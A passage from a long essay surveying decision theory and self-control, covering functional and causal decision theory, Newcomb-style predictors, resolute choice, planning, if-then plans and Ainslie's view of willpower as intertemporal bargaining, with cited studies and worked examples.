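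Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and she would have signed a contract to follow it, but she didn't know about the game in time. Under CDT and EDT she should now keep her $100, while an updateless agent hands it over. Paying here is harder to accept than paying the driver. The hitchhiker who pays is alive, probably because she is someone who pays, whereas the victim of the mugging loses $100 and would have gained only if the coin had landed the other way. Someone could reasonably want a theory on which one pays the driver and refuses the mugger, but to derive it from the rule of acting as one would have precommitted to act, she needs a principled reason to apply that rule to the driver and not to the mugger.

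In the other case, a CDT agent who can rewrite her own decision procedure for free does so at seven o'clock, expecting to meet Newcomb's problem later. Like the buyer of a device, she sees a benefit only if the prediction has not yet been made. She therefore instructs herself to take one box if the predictor examines her after seven, but both boxes if he made his prediction earlier, because she expects taking both to gain her an extra $1,000. If the predictor foresaw this at 6:59, he left the opaque box empty. The resulting agent is usually called "Son of CDT", which is also the title of Arbital's page on it.

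Soares and Fallenstein give a harsher example, called retro blackmail. A researcher has obtained an artificial agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself before he decides. An agent using CDT reasons that his prediction depends on the old code, so rewriting itself to refuse would not deter him and might cost it an extra $50 million. It therefore remains willing to pay, and the researcher, who can work this out, releases the virus. Even the ability to change anything about itself at no cost does not make a CDT agent follow FDT, because the agent still uses CDT to choose the changes.

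### One commitment to cover everything

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to make these conclusions easier to accept. LessWrong is the online forum where much of the thinking behind FDT developed. Schmied proposes making a single general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Someone who makes this commitment will pay the driver and refuse to pay blackmailers, much as FDT recommends, but will explain these choices as loyalty to her past self.

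Schmied's proposal does not require critics of FDT to believe that an agent can affect the past, or that paying at the cash machine is rational in the ordinary sense. Decision theory can go on studying which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" studies how people should make their future selves depart from those choices. A critic can even maintain that FDT's advice in the Bomb case, which leads to burning to death, is irrational. Wei Dai, who developed an early version of updateless choice, objected in the comments that Schmied gives up too soon on an account of rationality under which the agent could always do what is rational. Schmied largely agreed, but defended the proposal as a way to discuss the smaller claims first.

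Schmied also calls the commitment tautologically good, which seems hasty. By CDT's standard, it is good only for predictions that other people have yet to make, as with the agent who rewrites herself at seven o'clock. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. But suppose a woman borrowed money last year from a friend who judged her honest. If she makes the general commitment today, she has no reason under CDT to make it cover repaying that loan.

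It is also unclear what the agent is committed to do. One reader asked whether the commitment required holding out for $9 whenever two people had to agree on how to split $10. If both people held out for $9, they would be deadlocked, like Schelling's bargainers who had each said "cross my heart".

Schmied argues that a person can make such a commitment just by thinking, because telling yourself to get up early can itself get you up, and a brain is a physical system that can change its own later state. This shows that a resolution can work, but the runner in the opening section also made one and still went back to sleep. Schmied allows that whether anyone could keep the commitment with their life at stake is an empirical question. A person also can't easily check beforehand whether she will keep it, since she can feel committed and still give way later.

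### What devices are still for

On this view, humans use precommitment devices because they cannot make their decision procedures reliable enough, or visible enough to others. Schmied describes rules and dispositions as "leaky human approximations" of updateless choice. They can fail in situations a person did not anticipate, whereas an ideal agent would work out in each situation what she should have committed to. Unreliability alone can make a device valuable, as it did for the hitchhiker who had only a 90% chance of following through.

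Even an agent who always follows through on her decisions can benefit from a commitment that others can see. Suppose the driver is right only half the time. His guess is then unrelated to what the hitchhiker will do, so under FDT she keeps the money, and her expected loss is $500,000. An enforceable contract that he could read would reduce the loss to $1,000, so it would be worth up to $499,000 to her. Even if he were right 99% of the time, removing his remaining doubt would be worth $9,990. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents have no need for binding precommitments, they are assuming that other people can already predict these agents.

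According to Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the better the other party's predictions, the more fully FDT provides what he calls "costless commitment". If p is the driver's accuracy, B the value of his help and c the price, paying is the better policy when (2p − 1)B > pc. The hitchhiker's rescue is worth far more than its price, so the driver's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance. If his help were worth just twice its price, as an ordinary favour might be, he would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

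Topper also tested whether FDT agents would spread in a simulated population of 10,000, divided equally among FDT agents, agents who always cooperated and agents who always defected (as CDT agents do). They played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and each received a signal of the other's type that was 90% accurate. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. Their expected score in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. Higher scorers multiplied, so FDT agents came to dominate. Their advantage appeared only when signals were about 65% accurate, because at 60% or below they defected too.

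That simulation mostly tests FDT's view of counterfactuals, since the players are near-twins. Topper's simulations of transparent Newcomb are closer to the hitchhiker's problem. In six runs with random prizes and a predictor who was always better than chance, FDT quickly took over in three, where the predictor's accuracy was at least 68.9%. These results support the claim that being predictably willing to pay can be profitable when others read character only moderately well. But Topper built the readable signals into the model and included no impostors who looked like FDT agents and then defected. His CDT agents also couldn't buy a precommitment device, so we can't tell from the simulations how much of FDT's advantage a cheap contract would have removed.

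Topper argues that people are partly transparent, since otherwise poker players would have no reason to watch one another's faces. But a face may reveal long-standing habits better than it reveals a recently adopted theory of choice. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares theories by considering what would happen if one changed which theory an agent followed, and the result depends on how far her theory determines the prediction. If it has no influence, switching from CDT to FDT in Newcomb's problem costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. Someone who reads about FDT and decides to follow it may be in much the same position until the people around her notice the change.

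The runner has a different problem, because her preferences changed overnight although she learned nothing. An updateless agent sets aside what she has learned since the policy looked best, but that doesn't settle whether she should judge the policy by Sunday's preferences or Monday's. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer for solitary cases, but it relies on the similarity between this week's choice and next week's, so it belongs with the view of self-control as a bargain. Without that similarity, she would need a reason to stick to Sunday's plan simply because she had made it.

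## The view that plans and resolutions bind without outside help

The runner who went back to sleep at six o'clock had planned to run but had no device to hold her to the plan. If making the plan gave her a reason to carry it out, going back to sleep was a mistake, and someone who responded properly to her own plans would not need a penalty contract. Philosophers have defended the idea that plans give such reasons in two ways. Some point to what people lose when they cannot trust themselves to keep to a plan. Others argue that people have little time and attention when they act, so a plan is useless to anyone who keeps reconsidering it.

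### One walk home

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) recasts Ulysses as an office worker walking home. His usual route passes a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses would rather have dinner with Penelope and get a good night's sleep than spend the evening drinking, but he expects to change his mind when his friends call to him from inside. He could avoid this by taking another route home.

Suppose that when he leaves work, going straight home is worth 10 to him, going home by the longer route is worth 8, and an evening in the bar is worth 4. Outside the bar, the evening inside will seem worth 11, while the other two values stay the same. Three kinds of agent then do three different things:

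| Agent | On leaving work | Outside the bar | Value as judged on leaving work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | takes the usual route | goes in | 4 |
| Sophisticated | takes the longer route | never gets there | 8 |
| Resolute | takes the usual route | walks on home | 10 |

The longer route is a commitment device that leaves the agent worse off by 2. The sophisticated agent takes it because he expects to go in if he passes the bar. The resolute agent avoids this loss by keeping to his plan. He keeps to it because he adopted it as the best one, even though going in would come out ahead by 11 to 10 if he recalculated outside the bar. The term "resolute choice" comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

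### Cooperation between present and later selves

McClennen thought of an agent's resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray, 2013, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). Ulysses's two selves would both gain from such an arrangement. When he leaves work, he prefers walking straight home (10) to taking the long way round (8), and he still has that preference outside the bar. He takes the long way only because his earlier self cannot rely on his later one.

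By the time Ulysses reaches the bar, his earlier self has already trusted him, and nobody can withdraw that trust if he goes in. Game theory therefore treats sophisticated choice as the credible outcome. Jaffray replies that one person's successive selves share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which should help them cooperate. The claim about intentions is doubtful for human beings, since a partially naive agent misreads her own later intentions.

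Jaffray's main example involves no temptation. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one in three, than on black. Suppose someone with this preference can choose between two offers, and a coin toss comes before the draw.

- **The fixed offer** pays $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of winning the $100 is one in three whatever the mixture.
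- **The open offer** lets her see the coin first. She can then bet on red for $100, or take $2 plus a $100 bet on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

If she takes the open offer and plans to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, she gets $1 more than the fixed offer would pay, whatever happens. But once she has seen the coin, the plan requires her to bet on a colour with unknown odds, and she would switch to red. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so the open offer is worth no more to her than a $100 bet on red. She takes the fixed offer for the extra $1, and so gives up a dollar for certain. She dislikes unknown odds throughout, so a change of taste does not explain the loss. A resolute agent takes the open offer and follows the plan.

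One could be resolute by choosing the best plan at the start and never revising it, but that means comparing every possible plan, which soon becomes unmanageable, and it gives later selves no say. Jaffray proposes a procedure that needs less computation:

1. Assign trial probabilities to the events and find the plan with the highest expected gain. Repeat this with other sets of probabilities. Ordinary backward reasoning finds each plan quickly, and none of them is worse than some other plan whatever happens.
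2. Discard every branch that belongs to none of these plans.
3. Work backwards from the last choices. At each point, pick the continuation that the self at that point likes best, provided that the whole of it belongs to one of the plans from step 1. Later selves switch to it where necessary.

It matters that the selves choose a plan as a whole. Jaffray shows that if each self only avoids branches that appear in none of the good plans, the selves can combine pieces of several good plans into one that is, whatever happens, worse than some other plan.

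It is unrealistic to expect a self to accept every sacrifice, however large, so in a second version each self accepts a continuation only if it falls short of the best one available by no more than a fixed amount. The procedure can then fail, because each candidate may be unacceptable to at least one self. This version can be applied loosely to Ulysses, although his selves disagree more than Jaffray's do. Walking on is a loss of 1 by the standards he has outside the bar. He can go straight home if he will tolerate that loss, but he has to take the longer route if he will tolerate only 0.5. This is a useful way to describe limited willpower, but it takes the willingness to cooperate as given, and a sceptic about resolute choice wants to know why the later self should be willing to cooperate at all.

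### When to judge the plan

Resolute choice also depends on having made a resolution. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, compares making one to dropping an anchor when one recognises the best plan. Someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction is made has no such resolution, so McClennen's theory lets her take both boxes. A resolute agent, like someone who buys a precommitment device, has to think of the problem beforehand.

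David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) proposes, as Greene states it, that one should do an act now if, at some earlier time, following a plan that includes it would have maximised expected utility. One need not have actually resolved to follow the plan. Greene points out that this leaves the earlier time unspecified. Before the driver decides, the best plan is to pay him, but a minute afterwards the best plan is to keep the money.

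It is also not enough that the plan was best at some time or other, because that rule can give contradictory advice. Suppose that a psychologist gives you $1 million if he predicts that you will turn down $1,000. Before that, another psychologist gave you $1 billion if she predicted that you would accept it. Each is right 90% of the time. Before both predictions the best plan is to accept the $1,000, but between them it is to refuse. Greene therefore judges plans from the beginning of the agent's life or of everything. The agent need not have thought about the matter then. She asks now which plan would have been best, and she can use what she has since learned about how reliable the predictor is.

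This resembles updateless choice, but Greene moves the agent back in time without taking away her information. He argues that removing information can lead to a bad choice. An agent who knows nothing about her situation does not know whether the prediction has already happened. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it has, and the driver is almost perfectly reliable and wants more than $500,000 for a rescue worth $1 million. She will then judge that the best policy is to refuse him. If she could place herself before the prediction, she would agree to pay.

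Greene designed the proposal for problems with predictors, and it has the agent apply her present preferences to the earlier moment. Ulysses was himself a predictor when he left work, because he would have taken the longer route if he had expected to go into the bar. Suppose his forecasts about himself are right 90% of the time. By the values he has outside the bar, a policy of walking on is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, and a policy of going in is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 11 = 8.3. Walking on is the better policy as long as his forecasts are right more than 60% of the time. The proposal doesn't help the runner, because nothing she did on Sunday depended on a forecast of Monday. The preferences she has at six o'clock therefore favour staying in bed, whichever earlier moment she applies them to.

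Gauthier later adopted a stricter test, under which a person should continue with a plan only if she can expect to do better by completing it than she would have done by never adopting it. The hitchhiker's plan passes, because she is $1,000 poorer but would otherwise still be in the desert. The victim of counterfactual mugging has lost the toss, and paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had a policy of paying, so she should refuse. This is a principled reason to treat the driver and the mugger differently, although a person known to follow the test forgoes the $4,950 that a policy of paying was worth on average. If a union threatens a costly strike and the employer doesn't give way, striking also fails the test, because it leaves the union worse off than if it had made no threat. The union therefore cannot make the threat credible by resolve alone and needs a device.

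The test doesn't settle whose preferences count. By Sunday's preferences the runner's plan leaves her better off than having no plan, but by Monday's it leaves her worse off. (The toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays someone for intending to drink a mild poison whether or not she later drinks it, separates the value of a plan from the value of the act even more sharply.)

### Whether a decision alone can bind

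Jon Elster, whose book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the story a standard example, denied that a rational agent could be resolute. According to Verbeek, Elster held that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when she can have either. On this definition nobody can choose the option she prefers less, so a Ulysses who comes to prefer the bar will go in, whatever he decided at the office. Only a causal change can bind him, such as taking a route with no bar.

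Under the definition, if Ulysses walks on home, he must have preferred to. The definition therefore allows that people sometimes keep their resolutions, but it rules out describing them as acting against their preferences when they do. Verbeek rejects the definition and treats preferences as judgements about which option is better. Someone can then judge the bar better and still go home, and whether that is ever rational becomes an open question.

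Scott Shapiro stayed closer to Elster by arguing that a genuine decision is itself a causal commitment, because once Ulysses has decided to go home, going into the bar is no longer an option for him. Verbeek objects that this would cure weakness of will, since anyone who really decided to do the right thing would always do it. Shapiro's argument also explains why Ulysses cannot go in, when the question was why he shouldn't.

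Verbeek's own answer relies on human limits. At the office Ulysses has time to think. Outside the bar he has to answer his friends at once, so his judgement of the two evenings is more likely to be wrong. He therefore has a reason to settle the matter early and to disregard his new judgement later. He has learned nothing since he made the decision, and he expected to change his mind. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent and has noticed that older boys do not. Mark also expects his preferences to change, but he has no reason to think that he will judge worse at sixteen, so he should not resolve to avoid girls for life.

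Resolutions therefore suit people whose judgement may be clouded when the time comes, while devices, such as taking the longer route, suit people who expect to be unable to act on their decision. If what is good for them will really change, it is better to leave the choice open. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because the same change of mind often looks like corruption beforehand and like growing up afterwards. A student who resolves never to work for a bank may not know whether he resembles Ulysses or Mark.

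Richard Holton's account of resolutions fits this view. He defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand contrary inclinations that a person expects to have. Weakness of will is giving up such an intention too readily, even if the person by then judges that she should give it up. To keep a resolution, she needs to avoid reopening the question, because if she reconsiders under temptation she will probably conclude that she should give in. This explains how someone who has resolved not to drink can rationally walk past a bar without reconsidering, but it is less help once she has stopped outside and started weighing whether to go in.

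Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys such defences and others that assess a way of deliberating instead of a single act. If a way of deliberating benefits people because it sometimes leads them to act against their current preferences, perhaps it is rational to act as it directs. Andreou concludes that costly devices may be "a needlessly roundabout route", useful only to make up for irrational irresoluteness. Devices can also be hard to find and set up, and a procrastinator may put off arranging the device that would stop her procrastinating.

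Whether a person should rely on a resolution or a device depends on how often she keeps her resolutions. If Ulysses keeps his with probability p, the usual route is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) when he leaves work. The longer route is worth 8, so the usual route is better only if p is above two-thirds. A man who gives in half the time should take the longer route, even if he agrees with Andreou that giving in is irrational.

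### Creating a reason by deciding

Another objection to the view that plans bind is known as bootstrapping. If Ulysses had no sufficient reason to go home, it would be odd if he could create one just by deciding to go. If he could, people could justify foolish acts by planning them first.

The philosopher John Broome avoids this by distinguishing reasons from requirements. A reason favours an act and has some weight, whereas a requirement has no weight and can govern a combination of attitudes and acts. Ulysses is required either to go home or to give up his decision to go, but deciding gives him no new reason to go home. Verbeek replies that this leaves out what makes plans useful, because the requirement does not discourage Ulysses from giving up the decision as soon as his friends call.

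Govert den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows them because the doctor is better placed to judge, and she doesn't reconsider them each time she takes a pill. Similarly, a decision Ulysses makes at the office has authority over him outside the bar, as long as he was the better judge at the office. The decision gives specific form to his existing reason to avoid mistakes under pressure, rather than creating a reason from nothing.

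Verbeek thinks that decisions sometimes create reasons. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails, and it lands tails. Fairness now requires her to give it to Jane, but only because she chose to assign tails to Jane. This is a good example of a decision that creates a reason, but the reason depends on fairness to Peter and Jane, so it doesn't show that a solitary person can create one. Verbeek tends to accept den Hartogh's account in the case of Ulysses.

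On that account, a plan binds someone only if she judged better when she made it than she does when the time comes to act. The runner's plan often meets this condition, because at six o'clock she is half asleep and likely to overrate another hour in bed. The hitchhiker's plan doesn't, because once in the city she makes no mistake about the costs and benefits of paying. FDT gives almost the opposite results, since under it the hitchhiker should pay, but a solitary runner with no later choices like this one gets little reason to keep to her plan.

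### Plans as a way to save thought

The case for plans is stronger without the assumption that people can recalculate whenever they like. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, by Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), sketches the design of a rational agent, human or artificial, with limited time to reason. A major role of plans in this design is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. Michael Bratman is the philosopher most associated with the view of people as planning agents.

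Plans start out incomplete. Someone who decides to attend a conference settles the date and leaves until later how to travel and what to wear. The plan then sets the next problem, which is how to get there, and filters the possible solutions. The agent normally doesn't weigh an option that conflicts with the plan, such as a faculty meeting on the same day. An override lets a conflicting option through the filter if it shows some sign of being important enough to justify reconsidering the plan. The filter will sometimes exclude an option that would have been better, and the agent accepts this to avoid weighing every option.

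An ideal agent with unlimited time would not need this filter, so on this account plans bind because the agent is limited. McClennen's argument, by contrast, applies to agents who can calculate perfectly well. The filter also helps with temptation, because a Ulysses who never compares the bar with home never finds that the bar scores 11. But a filter built to save thought won't necessarily be good at self-control. The override has to respond to options that look unusually valuable, and a temptation looks that way to the person tempted. It is hard to say how easily such options should trigger reconsideration.

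People can also choose among ways of limiting thought. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, develops a classification that he first worked out with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A second-order decision is a choice of strategy for avoiding or simplifying later decisions, and the strategies place the effort at different times:

| Strategy | Thought beforehand | Thought at the time | On the walk home |
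|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | much | little | never enter the bar on a weeknight |
| Presumption | much | little, unless there may be an exception | go home unless it is a friend's birthday |
| Delegation | little | possibly much, by whoever decides | let Penelope decide |
| Small steps | little | little each time | have one beer, then see |

Sunstein recommends keeping the combined burden of deciding and of making mistakes as low as possible, though he warns that the two have no common scale. If we ignore that warning and measure both in minutes, we can see why rules suit repeated choices. Suppose a rule takes an hour to work out and saves five minutes of thought each time it applies. After 12 uses, it has saved as much time as it took. If it also gives the wrong answer one time in 20, and each wrong answer is as bad as losing 40 minutes, the average saving falls to three minutes and the rule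 needs 20 uses to make up the hour.

Small steps work well when someone lacks information and can reverse course, as when a student tries several subjects before choosing one. They are dangerous when each step is pleasant and the harm comes from the total, as with cigarettes or gambling. Rules are better in those cases if people keep them. Sunstein notes that people who can't keep a rule do the hard thinking beforehand and still struggle each time, so they might as well have had no rule.

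He also counts procrastination as a kind of delegation, in which a person leaves a decision to her future self. This can be sensible, because next month's self may know more or be in a better mood to decide. A person who precommits expects the opposite, that her later self will decide worse. A bounded agent has reason to trust her later self, who will have more information, but also reason to distrust that self, who will be under more pressure. Which reason is stronger varies from one choice to the next, so no general theory can show that she should always bind herself or always wait.

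### If-then plans and the evidence for them

Psychologists have extensively tested implementation intentions, or if-then plans, which link a situation to a response, such as "If I feel hungry in the office, then I will go and buy a salad." Verbeek's Ulysses makes such a plan, though not under that name, when he decides that if his friends call him over, he will wave and tell them he'll see them another night.

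The proposed mechanism has two parts. Laboratory experiments suggest that forming the plan makes people quicker to notice the situation and creates a strong association between the situation and the response, according to *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026). The response then starts quickly and with little conscious thought. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe this as delegating control of the action to the situation. In Sunstein's terms, the strategy takes little effort, because a person can make the plan in a minute and needs hardly any thought when the time comes.

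Early estimates of the effect were large. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with an average effect of d = 0.65, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) describes a more recent analysis of 642 comparisons, in which the effect was 0.43 for the subgroup with clearly identifiable if-then plans. That subgroup leaned towards laboratory studies where researchers supplied the plan. For healthy eating, three successive meta-analyses put the effect at 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and the last figure fell to 0.12 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results.

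Melum and Martiny-Huenger's own analysis covers trials on fruit and vegetables with 2,399 adults. They included only plans with a cue that people can perceive, a response they can carry out immediately, and an explicit link between the two. "Go for a run on Thursday at 6 p.m." does not qualify, because nothing in the person's surroundings sets it off. The control groups were encouraged to eat better but got no help forming such plans. Based on what participants reported eating, those who made if-then plans ate 0.29 more portions a day than the controls (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48), or about 23 grams.

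In children, Breitwieser and Reinelt found that these plans had an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies with 12,957 participants (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41), though the effect varied widely between studies. It was larger in studies of younger children and, in some analyses, of children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. If that pattern is real, these plans help most where self-control is weakest, which is where a theory for limited agents most depends on them working.

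Large field trials with recorded behaviour also point to modest gains. Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent employees a letter about flu vaccination, and adding a prompt to write down a date and time raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask voters when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 4.1 points higher than among people who were not called, though the call itself may account for part of the difference. Both prompts were closer to ordinary scheduling than to strict if-then plans.

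Gains of this size would make a device unnecessary for only a few people. Ulysses needs his resolution to hold more than two-thirds of the time before the usual route is worth the risk. An if-then plan that raised his chance of holding to it by 4 points would change his best choice only if that chance was already between about 63% and two-thirds. Someone who usually gives in would do so less often with the plan, but he should still take the longer route.

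The mechanism also bears on the dispute between Elster and Verbeek. If an if-then plan works by building an automatic response, it is a causal change that Ulysses makes to himself, and Elster could accept it as a commitment device that is free to use. The trials show that making a plan alters what people do, but not that the plan gives them a reason to act, since a reflex installed by hypnosis could produce the same results.

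Some writers on self-control claim that the stronger the temptation, the more concrete a self-commitment must be. They argue that someone who commits to an abstract policy can still choose, under temptation, what to notice and which cases the policy covers. A man who resolves to be a good husband can persuade himself that one beer is consistent with his resolution, which is harder if he has resolved to wave and keep walking. This would be a serious problem for Schmied's single general commitment, because the agent would have to work out what the commitment requires while being tempted.

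The research supports part of this claim. If-then plans have had larger effects than looser ones, and rehearsing the plan also helps. The averages above don't test whether stronger temptations require more concrete plans. But a concrete plan covers only a narrow range of situations. A plan to wave when friends call from the bar doesn't help Ulysses when they telephone him at home, so a person who relies on such plans needs many of them and has to foresee the occasions for each.

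## The view that self-control is a bargain with one's later choices

The runner's alarm will also ring at six tomorrow and on most mornings after that. If going back to sleep today makes her more likely to do it again, she could lose far more than one run. George Ainslie, the psychologist who likened self-control to Schelling's bargaining, built a theory of willpower on this idea. On his account, a person treats each choice as a test case that predicts her later choices of the same kind. She resists temptation because, if she gave in, she would lose the whole series of benefits she had been expecting. She needs no outside device and, unlike a resolute agent, she doesn't have to act against her preferences at the time.

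### Why grouping choices favours patience

Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, starts from experiments in which people and animals discounted delayed rewards along a hyperbolic curve. With delay measured in days, a simple version is

value = amount / (1 + delay).

A reward loses half its value over the first day of delay, but only about 9% of what remains over the tenth. (Ainslie's general formula multiplies the delay by a factor for the person's impatience, which is 1 here.)

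Suppose someone can have 6 units now or 10 units a day later. The 10 is worth 10/2 = 5 to her now, so she takes the 6. Five days earlier she planned to wait, because the 6 was then worth 1 and the 10 was worth 1.43. Now suppose she gets the same offer every day, and today's choice also determines her next few choices.

| Choices settled together | Value now of always taking the 6 | Value now of always waiting for the 10 |
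|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.83 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.83 |

With four choices, she prefers to wait, even today. Waiting loses her 1 unit on today's choice but gains her 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5 on the next three, because she prefers the 10 to the 6 when both are still in the future.

Discounting at a constant rate, which economists call exponential, gives no such reversal. If every day of delay halves a reward's value, the first choice is again 6 against 5, but the later ones are 3 against 2.5, 1.5 against 1.25 and so on. Four together come to 11.25 against 9.38. Since the 6 is ahead in every pair, it stays ahead however many pairs she adds. (The beta-delta model does allow a reversal, because only today's reward gets the extra weight.)

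### Experiments on grouped choices

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello. The participants preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by another ten days. When Kirby and Guastello told them that they would face the same choice four more times, 33% switched to the larger sum, although they could choose differently each time. When the experimenters also suggested that today's choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46% switched, but the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to make a single choice for the whole series, 84% switched.

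Grouping had the same effect on students choosing between amounts of pizza and on rats choosing between amounts of sugar water. Ainslie takes the result in rats as evidence that the effect comes from the discount curve itself and not from anything people learn about willpower. A 2019 review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, counted four experiments on grouping, three of which found that it made people more patient.

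Most of these experiments were flawed because grouping the rewards also made the total larger, and people are more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, therefore kept the totals at $500 and $1,000, split them into one, three or nine instalments, and asked 252 adults how long they would wait for the larger amounts. The typical delay per instalment rose from 266 days for single payments to 443 days for three and 715 days for nine, close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, found a similar effect in 302 smokers, and it was greater for losses than for gains. A smoker might therefore do better to picture a series of harms from smoking than a series of benefits from stopping.

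The money in both studies was hypothetical. Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, raise a separate worry about experiments with money, that people may take the immediate sum because they doubt the later one will arrive. This could explain some of the human results, but it is hard to apply to rats.

The larger gap is that these experiments either impose the link between choices or suggest it to participants, whereas in Ainslie's theory people must make the link themselves. He concedes that this part of the theory is hard to test by experiment.

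### What ties today's choice to tomorrow's

The person facing four daily choices would most like to take the 6 today and wait on the other three days, which is worth 13.83 to her now, against 12.83 for waiting every time. But tomorrow she will see the same advantage in making an exception, and if she has been saying "just this once" for five years, she can no longer believe that today's exception will be the only one.

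Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, illustrate the point with a smoker who craves a cigarette and can barely resist. If she became certain that she would smoke a packet a day from tomorrow whatever she did now, resisting would seem pointless. She would probably also have the cigarette if she became certain that she would never smoke again after today. If this is right, she resists only while she thinks that her later choices are still open and that this one bears on them.

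Ainslie compares self-control to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and later selves. Each day, the person would like to indulge that day and abstain on all the others, but she prefers abstaining every day to indulging every day. The threat of retaliation can keep two people cooperating. Tomorrow's self has no wish to punish today's, but a lapse may make her doubt that her rule to abstain will last, which gives her less reason to keep it.

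To model a lapse, experimenters falsely told players who were cooperating in such a game, on one occasion, that their partner had defected. This raised defection for many rounds. When both players were defecting, a false report of cooperation had no effect beyond the next round. Trust was easier to destroy than to create, though this was trust between two people rather than within one person. Evidence from drinkers is closer to the theory. Ainslie (2013) reports in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* that alcoholic volunteers felt craving when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had, but not when they drank alcohol without knowing it. So what a lapse means to the drinker may contribute more to a relapse than the alcohol's chemical effects.

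### Lapses as evidence about one's own willpower

An agent who knew herself perfectly could undo the bargain by reasoning backwards. On the last of the four days there is no later choice to protect, so she will take the 6. She foresees this, so she has nothing to protect on the third day either, and so on back to today. If the series has no known end, a rule can survive, but so can almost any other pattern of behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole avoid both problems by assuming that people do not know how strong their willpower is and cannot accurately remember past cravings, but do remember what they did and draw conclusions from it.

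Suppose a woman is trying to drink less over two days. Each day she can start drinking at lunchtime, which is worth 8 to her. If she tries to stay sober but gives in that evening, the day is worth 9. If she holds out, she gets 19 in later benefits and suffers a craving of 6, which leaves 13. Temptation distorts these values. At lunchtime, the 8 feels like 10. In the evening, the craving feels like 8 if her will is strong and 10.5 if it is weak. She learns which it is only during the craving, and by the next day she has forgotten how it felt.

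The argument starts from the second evening:

1. On the second evening, she has no later choices to protect. Holding out gains her 19 − 9 = 10, so she holds out if her will is strong and gives in if it is weak.
2. At lunchtime on the second day, she tries to stay sober only if she thinks there is at least a 25% chance that her will is strong. At 25%, trying is worth 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 9 = 10, which equals the felt value of drinking at once.
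3. On the first evening, if her will is weak, giving in feels better by 0.5. But if she remembers the lapse, she will conclude that her will is weak, start drinking at lunchtime and get 8 instead of 9. If she has an 80% chance of remembering, the expected loss is 0.8, so she holds out.

If her chance of remembering is only 40%, the expected loss is 0.4 and she gives in. This could explain why keeping a record helps people control themselves even though it removes no options and imposes no fine. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ainslie's report that patients who write down their impulsive acts commit fewer of them.

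The example assumes that she began at least 25% confident. A lapse would lower her confidence, but holding out does not raise it, because she would have held out whether her will was strong or weak. If she begins somewhat below 25%, she holds out only some of the time when her will is weak, so holding out raises her confidence a little, which can be enough for her to try again.

If a device kept her sober on the first day, she would learn nothing about her will, and at lunchtime on the second day she would not try to stay sober. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that outside control helps people with very little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to those with plenty. They reach the same conclusion about strict parents, whose children may learn less about controlling themselves. Ordinary decision theory can allow for this, but the value it assigns to a device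 should then include the device's effect on the buyer's confidence in herself.

### Rules that are too rigid

Some days are harder than others, and a sensible rule would allow for that. Someone who runs every day should not run in an ice storm, and a dieter may reasonably accept a dessert that her host has made specially. When she looks back, though, she has to decide whether she had a good excuse or was merely weak. Bénabou and Tirole find four patterns of behaviour that this can produce:

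- **Impulsive:** she ignores what a lapse would show, and gives in whenever her will is too weak for the craving.
- **Flexible:** she holds out on ordinary days and gives in on very hard ones.
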